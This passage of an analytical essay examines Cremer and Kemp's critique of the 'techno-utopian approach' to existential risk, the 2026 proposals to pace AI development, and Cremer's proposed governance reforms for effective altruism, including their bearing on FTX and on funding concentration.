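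The main example in "Democratising Risk" is Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. One such technology would be a weapon of mass destruction that anybody could make at home. Bostrom describes a possible defence in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the recordings.

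Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom "argues for the need for" global surveillance. Several forum readers objected that his argument is conditional, that he does not claim to know whether his hypothesis is true, and that he discusses at length how despots could abuse the system. Cremer answered that it makes no difference whether he wants global surveillance, because what matters is how readers take his work. Bostrom published the work in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and a popular version urges people with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes.

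The critics are right about what Bostrom argued. Cremer and Kemp mention the hypothetical reading in a footnote, but that does not correct their main text. Cremer's separate claim about readers is reasonable, but it needs evidence that some official has used the idea, and she offered none.

The same readers objected most to the paper's treatment of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp call it "unclear" why this should work better than bans. One reader found this egregious given that more than twenty reviewers had seen the draft, and said that the paper often made claims without arguing for them. Cremer replied that she and Kemp were listing open questions, that answering every counterargument would have made a long paper longer, and that differential development lacked peer-reviewed support.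 The reader answered that pointing out faulty assumptions is a way of arguing against something. That seems fair, since Cremer and Kemp conclude that the TUA is flawed and dangerous.

Another reader supplied part of the missing case. A ban works only if every capable country obeys it, and the military and economic rewards for cheating are large. Enforcing it might take the kind of global authority that Cremer and Kemp fear. One country can develop a protective technology, such as a better vaccine, without any such agreement. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against weather warfare as proof that states can give up a technology, though states probably gave up much less by renouncing weather warfare than they would by renouncing advanced AI. Their strongest argument is that differential development requires someone to know, years ahead, which inventions will protect people and which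 will endanger them.

### The case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp propose sending policy recommendations on extinction to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argue that humanity's future belongs to everyone, that diverse groups judge better, and that voters would block extreme measures.

"Democratising Risk" bases its claim about better judgement on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore has used to defend democracy. In a simple example, a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1 to 4 points. Each agent starts at one solution and moves to the best one it can find.

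| Starting solution | Agent A ends at | Agent B ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A averages 3.75 points and B averages 2.75. Ten copies of A also average 3.75, because they all get stuck at solution 3. A mixed team always reaches 4, since B can take over where A stops. Hong and Page assume that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some agent can improve on it, and that one agent is the best on average. Under these assumptions, the top scorers in a large enough pool are all copies of that agent, and a large enough random group beats them. Hong and Page also ran simulations without copies, in which random teams narrowly beat teams of top scorers.

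The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, that the theorem as stated contained an error and was trivial once repaired, because its assumptions guarantee that the random group succeeds and that the "best" group has identical members. She also argued that randomness explained the simulation results better than diversity did. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that random teams win because their members search in different ways. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that the result depends on how random the problem is, and warned against reading it too broadly. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's use of the theorem.

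Even on a charitable reading, the theorem fits Cremer and Kemp's problem poorly. It assumes that all the agents share one scale of value and recognise a better solution when they see it, whereas Cremer and Kemp's complaint is that people disagree about which futures are good. The theorem is also about searching for solutions, but they use it to claim better predictions. Page has a separate result for predictions, which says that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Diversity reduces the group's error there, but individual accuracy matters just as much. The claim that diversity "trumps" ability therefore has to rest on the record of real citizens' assemblies, which Cremer and Kemp call promising.

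Their fail-safe argument is stronger. Democracies rarely have famines or fight one another, and few voters would agree to let a billion living people die for a tiny increase in the chance of a posthuman future. But the argument depends on voters' self-interest, which gives them good reason to stop a catastrophe that would kill them and much less reason to stop one that would arrive in 200 years.

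This is why the reader who complained about missing arguments also asked about future generations, who cannot vote. Cremer's reply in the thread did not address this. She could have said that experts cannot consult future generations either, so living people have to speak for them under any system. That would not settle whether an assembly of today's citizens would speak for them better than experts would.

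### The reprint and the label

Cremer and Kemp's 2024 chapter is almost the same text as "Democratising Risk". In a new list of highlights, they state their charges more bluntly and say that the TUA suits elites who themselves add to existential risk. Their definition of existential ethics now includes how societies should be organised in the present. They left the passage on Bostrom's surveillance argument unchanged and repeated the life-years slip and the wrong date.

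The term "techno-utopian approach" caught on mainly among people who already followed the dispute. In the forum thread, even hostile readers used the abbreviation, and one called the description accurate. A later label, TESCREAL, spread much more widely. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined it in 2023, as Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a London student newspaper. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

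Both labels include transhumanism and longtermism, and Torres is a personal link between them. Cremer says that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft before she joined in December 2020, and that the collaboration ended because she wanted a discussion within effective altruism while Torres wanted to warn people away from it. The labels reflect that difference. Readers can accept or reject the TUA's premises one at a time, whereas TESCREAL names movements with a shared history, which makes it more useful for tracing influence but easier to use against people who hold only some of the views.

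### The calls of 2026 to slow AI

Cremer and Kemp wrote that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, and that for AI it recommended safety research over delay. One forum reader disagreed at the time and said they regularly saw proposals to stop or regulate AI. By 2026, AI companies themselves were making such proposals.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but do not ask for an immediate halt (Nolan 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that companies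 may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios.

In November Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

These proposals undermine an assumption that Cremer and Kemp had attacked, that nobody can slow AI. But the proposals are closer to differential technological development than to the bans and moratoriums they wanted the field to consider, because the delay is meant to give protective measures time to catch up.

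The letter and Amodei's measures also do little to give the public a say. The letter is an appeal from employees to a government, and the measures would let officials, professional evaluators and the companies decide. Voters would have influence through the governments they elect, more than they have over a company's private decision. Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary citizens to deliberate on the recommendations before anyone adopted them. The French citizens' convention on climate, one of their examples, took about nine months, several times as long as the wait Amodei proposes.

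## Her account of power in effective altruism and her proposals for reform

Cremer also wanted effective altruism (EA) to spread its decisions over more people. She began making that case in her 2020 forum post on value alignment, before she joined Kemp's project.

EA organisations often said they wanted "value-aligned" colleagues, but Cremer could not find a public definition of the term. In the documents she collected, it could mean supporting EA, sharing its worldview, or working on the problems it ranks highest. She took it to mean agreeing on fundamentals and sharing enough of the movement's habits, such as its diet, donations and favourite blogs, to pass an unstated threshold. She granted that agreement is useful, since a team that had to keep debating the scientific method would get little done.

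She worried about what happens over several years, even without bad intentions, when a few institutions hand out money, jobs and reputation. They choose people who agree with them, and staff move between the organisations that give grants and the ones that receive them. Members think of the leaders as exceptionally intelligent, so anyone puzzled by a leader's decision has to wonder whether they have failed to understand it. Small disagreements remain welcome and reassure everybody that the movement can take criticism, but a fundamental disagreement makes the critic look slow, or like an outsider. People who don't fit in leave or never join, so the next round of hiring draws on a narrower group.

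Her numerical evidence came from surveys. In 2019, 81% of the effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism and 3% favoured deontology, whereas philosophers split about evenly between the two. Cremer allowed that consequentialism might be correct and that effective altruists might be better at seeing it. A more ordinary explanation is that a movement for doing the most good attracts people who already judge acts by their outcomes. The members would share blind spots either way, but self-selection could produce their agreement without pressure from funders. Cremer acknowledged that most of her other evidence was her own experience between 2015 and 2020.

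In January 2023, Cremer described a leaked document in her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk*. According to the article, people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body, were testing a score for conference attendees in 2019. The score, called PELTIV for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", included IQ and being value-aligned. People with an average IQ lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 gained them. People working on poverty or climate change scored low, while those working on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. Thirteen points equalled three million "aligned dollars", or about $230,000 a point.

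The person behind PELTIV told Cremer that they had discarded it. Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, started a forum thread about the article, where one reader compared PELTIV to the databases that charities and companies keep on potential supporters. That comparison explains why people were scored, but not why work on poverty got low marks. Even as a draft, PELTIV is the best documentary support for Cremer's claim that some leaders ranked people by agreement.

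### The dispute over publishing "Democratising Risk"

When Cremer and Kemp announced their paper on the forum in December 2021, they said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. The paper was in its 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. After saying that EA welcomed criticism, some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared that it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy.

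Cremer and Kemp named nobody and wrote that they did not know whether the fear was warranted. It is also unclear whether the attempts to stop the paper amounted to strong advice, a threat or something in between. When a reader asked, Cremer replied at length but did not answer that question.

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, replied in the thread that he was sorry about what had happened and would be excited to fund in-depth criticism. Another funder, identified there only as Nick, said the paper would not be a "black mark" in any decision he made. Somebody speaking for Open Philanthropy was glad to see the paper published and said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, also offered money for critiques.

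These replies are good evidence that the funders had no wish to punish anyone, at least in public. People may still have been afraid and kept quiet, because they can be wrong about what a funder wants. In Kinstler (2022), *The good delusion*, an article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, many disenchanted effective altruists asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants or job opportunities. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that the community retaliates, and Cremer still had her doctoral funding from the Future of Humanity Institute a year after the paper came out. So there is good evidence that people feared retaliation, but not that it happened.

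A critic in the thread suspected Cremer of treating any disagreement as proof of her point. The suspicion has some merit, because if a hostile reception shows that EA punishes criticism and a friendly one shows that it welcomes criticism without acting on it, no reception could be evidence against her view. A fairer test is whether EA gives fundamental criticism a specific public answer.

In the same thread, Michael Plant, a happiness researcher, wrote that he had argued to GiveWell's staff about once a year since 2015 that they should give more weight to mental health and self-reported well-being. He felt dismissed, and their objections seemed to change every time. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that he had looked into the subject in 2015, found weak measures and unconvincing studies, and moved on. The employee had published some interview notes but no report, so although one funder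 had considered and rejected the idea, Plant had no written argument to respond to. The exchange supports Cremer's demand for transparency more than her suspicion that dissent is suppressed.

A later commenter accused Cremer and Kemp of deception for not disclosing Torres's part in the early draft. Cremer confirmed Torres's involvement but said that the reviewers whose behaviour she had described did not know about it, and that the paper was completely different by then. If so, hostility to Torres cannot explain their reaction. But she also said that she and Kemp had dropped the co-authorship partly because Torres's name would make effective altruists discount the arguments. Readers judging her account of the paper's reception would have wanted to know that in 2021.

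### The reform list

Cremer drafted *EA Structural Reforms* in response to the funders' offers and circulated it among them first. She was fairly sure of the ideas in List A and wanted someone hired full time to work out the options and implement one. She thought the ideas in List B deserved research before anybody decided on them.

| List A: firm proposals | List B: tentative proposals |
|---|---|
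| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | Full access for good journalists |
| Every institution lists its funding sources | More staff from outside EA |
| Detailed conflict-of-interest reports on grants | A survey of intellectual diversity |
| Reliance on EA funding falls by 50% within five years | Directors and chief executives no longer decide on strategy, grants and hiring |
| Collective funding decisions within five years | An independent "counter foundation" to investigate EA and other philanthropy |
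| A yearly vote on members' worries, with a promise to address the top ones | A "red team" to look for faults |

In List A, Cremer also wanted conference organisers to explain whom they admit, and to hold debates with critics and lesser-known members instead of friendly on-stage chats with leaders. She gave almost no reasons for any item, and said she would write her reasons out only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

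The 50% target would be hard to meet for an institute that relies heavily on EA money. If an institute gets $9 million of its $10 million budget from EA sources, halving its reliance means going from 90% to 45%. With the same total budget, its outside income would have to rise from $1 million to $5.5 million. If it kept all its EA money, it would need $11 million from outside, since 9 is 45% of 20. Cremer wanted the target because it would require an institute to convince people who do not already share its outlook. Some good but unfashionable research would probably fail to convince them.

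Collective funding is the most radical item on List A. For example, a laboratory might ask for $200,000 to test lamps that kill airborne viruses. Supporters and critics would first publish their arguments, and anybody could respond. A panel of five specialists in infection control and 20 effective altruists drawn at random would then vote. One specialist and 13 of the effective altruists might support the grant, while four specialists and seven effective altruists oppose it.

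| Weight of each specialist | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 14 | 11 | Grant approved |
| 4 votes | 17 | 23 | Grant refused |

The list specifies only that the process should weigh experts "appropriately", and here the outcome depends on that weight. Chance could also affect the outcome, because a random 20 members would include 13 or more supporters about 13% of the time even if the whole membership were evenly divided.

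Cremer also suggested quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and casting *v* votes on one proposal uses *v*² credits. With 100 credits, a voter could cast ten votes on one grant or five votes on each of four grants. This gives people who care strongly about a grant more influence over it, though each extra vote takes more credits than the last. A more cautious experiment on her list leaves the existing committee in charge and asks a random sample of members to evaluate its decisions afterwards.

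### Whose money it is

In their announcement, Cremer and Kemp had called for breaking up the big funding bodies. A reader pointed out that most of these are private foundations, and asked who "we" were and how anyone would break them up. A later forum post, "The EA community does not own its donors' money", made the same objection. Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main donors, are under no obligation to let a random sample of strangers spend their fortune, and if they disliked the result of a vote, they could take their money elsewhere.

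One reader agreed that more varied funders would help, but said they would not be enough. An applicant is no better off than with one funder if they all think alike, and if they disagree too much, some will pay for work that others consider harmful. Someone else replied that even like-minded funders are less likely to all turn down the same person over a personal quarrel, which seems right and is a modest, achievable gain.

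After FTX collapsed, Cremer defended her proposals in forum comments, posting as CarlaZoeC. She wrote that they were standard measures against misconduct in large organisations, and that she had never asked for every procedure to be fully democratic. She argued that outsiders could demand answers because the movement claims to analyse risks on behalf of all humanity. One critic compared this to stopping Frodo on his way to destroy the ring and questioning him about his decision procedures. Cremer replied that, given what she knew about EA, she would not entrust it with the ring.

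The ownership objection defeats any plan to compel donors, so Cremer had to persuade a handful of powerful people to reduce their own power. The objection does not show that donors choose well on their own, however, and her list begins with small pots of money in a "safe cause area", which a donor could agree to without giving up much.

### The exchange with MacAskill

Cremer took the list to MacAskill in February 2022 and spent an hour in his Oxford office arguing for it. Afterwards she emailed him and his team at the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation, with steps for testing decentralised grant-making. She offered advice but said they should hire someone else to lead the project. By her account, he said he was busy and would forward the email to his team, and she never heard from them.

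According to Kinstler's article, MacAskill told Cremer that he wanted to support more critical work. She came away thinking that he considered the existing ways of raising and distributing money rigorous enough. He disputes that, and told Kinstler that he favoured "increasing donor diversity". The two accounts could both be largely true, because someone can want more donors without wanting to change how donors decide. Neither account describes an outright refusal, and the proposals seem to have lapsed because nobody took them on.

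The effective altruism movement set up a contest for criticism of itself, which offered $100,000 according to *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers*. Cremer was unimpressed because a contest produces essays but leaves the same people making the decisions. After FTX collapsed, she says, MacAskill tweeted that he had been wrong to give institutional safeguards a low priority. She was annoyed that it had taken a collapse for him to acknowledge this, but called it "ridiculous" to blame him alone.

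### Would the reforms have caught FTX?

The public version of Cremer's proposed reforms dates from 12 November 2022, the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to the reading list for the podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* FTX had lent billions of dollars of its clients' money to Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Cremer had interviewed for a job at Alameda in 2018, on the recommendation of a senior effective altruist. She found the interview day strange and didn't pursue the job because of what she calls a "vaguely negative gut feeling".

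In her Vox article, she blamed EA's reliance on the good intentions of individuals, rather than longtermism or utilitarianism. She argued that institutions should have kept risk-taking in check, and that whistleblower incentives and democratic grant-making would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried.

Jan Kulveit, replying in Griffes's thread, found this unconvincing. He argued that Sequoia Capital, Temasek and SoftBank had billions at stake and expertise in judging companies, yet missed the fraud, so it would be odd to expect a typical grant recipient to do better. Griffes answered that the investors had been rushing to close deals in a hot market, while prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit replied that Sequoia had invested in July 2021, so it had plenty of time afterwards to notice irregularities. He accepted that people who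 advised Bankman-Fried might have been better judges of his character, but said that Cremer's article was about ordinary members.

Kulveit is probably right about detection. The misuse of clients' money took place inside FTX, where a whistleblower scheme for EA organisations would not have reached most of the people who knew. Conflict-of-interest reports would have shown that the movement's leaders were close to Bankman-Fried, which was already known. Cremer herself notes that Enron's reports of this kind were thorough and that its executives evaded them.

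Griffes has the better argument about warnings. *Time* later reported that former Alameda colleagues had taken concerns about Bankman-Fried to EA leaders as early as 2018. FTX did not yet exist, so the concerns can't have been about its customers, but they were about the man whose money the movement later accepted. Cremer also pointed to reports that some organisations had quietly turned down FTX's money. A protected way to make such concerns public might have led grantees to ask for money up front, or to avoid planning their lives around it.

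Diversifying funding would have helped most, because it limits the damage whether or not anyone spots a fraud. If EA donors fail, an institute that gets 45% of its income from them loses at most half as much as one that gets 90%. But Cremer proposed this in February 2022 with a five-year deadline, and FTX collapsed nine months later, so most of the work would have remained undone even if every institution had agreed at once. She was more careful on the forum than in Vox, writing that the measures reduce risk but don't eliminate it and that FTX had not "proven" them right.

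FTX's charity had also gone further towards decentralised giving than most of the movement, with a re-granting programme that gave other people budgets to award grants on their own judgement. Cremer welcomed the programme, though she knew of no data on how well it worked. The decision-makers all depended on one man's fortune, so spreading out the decisions did not protect the grantees when that fortune vanished.

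### What has changed since

Cremer's list had some influence on other reformers. *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, part of a long critique from inside the movement in January 2023, puts in italics the proposals taken from her, some of them "outright stolen". In 2023 the EA Forum began holding donation elections, in which users vote on how to divide a small pot among charities. These elections resemble the first experiment on her List A, but they are open to all users and lack her random sample and weighting of experts. No large EA funder appears to have handed its main grant decisions to members, and the research body on collective decision-making that she asked Open Philanthropy to fund does not seem to exist.

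FTX's charity put over $130 million into the movement in 2022, by Kinstler's count, and FTX's collapse left funding more concentrated in Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation later withdrew from several areas of work, which showed how much can depend on two people's priorities. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is looking for other donors, which could make funding somewhat less concentrated.

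Much larger sums may be coming. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Fortune*'s October 2026 article on the company's share structure. At that valuation, a hypothetical founder with 1% of the company would have a stake worth $17.5 billion, of which $14 billion would be pledged. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion by late 2025. How much of the pledged money will go to EA causes, and when, is unknown.

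If a large share does, the field will have more big donors than in 2021, and an applicant whom one donor rejects will be able to apply to another. But the new fortunes all depend on one company's share price. They would also create the kind of conflict of interest that Cremer's disclosure rules are meant to address, because a researcher who studies whether Anthropic's models are safe could depend on grants from the people who built them.
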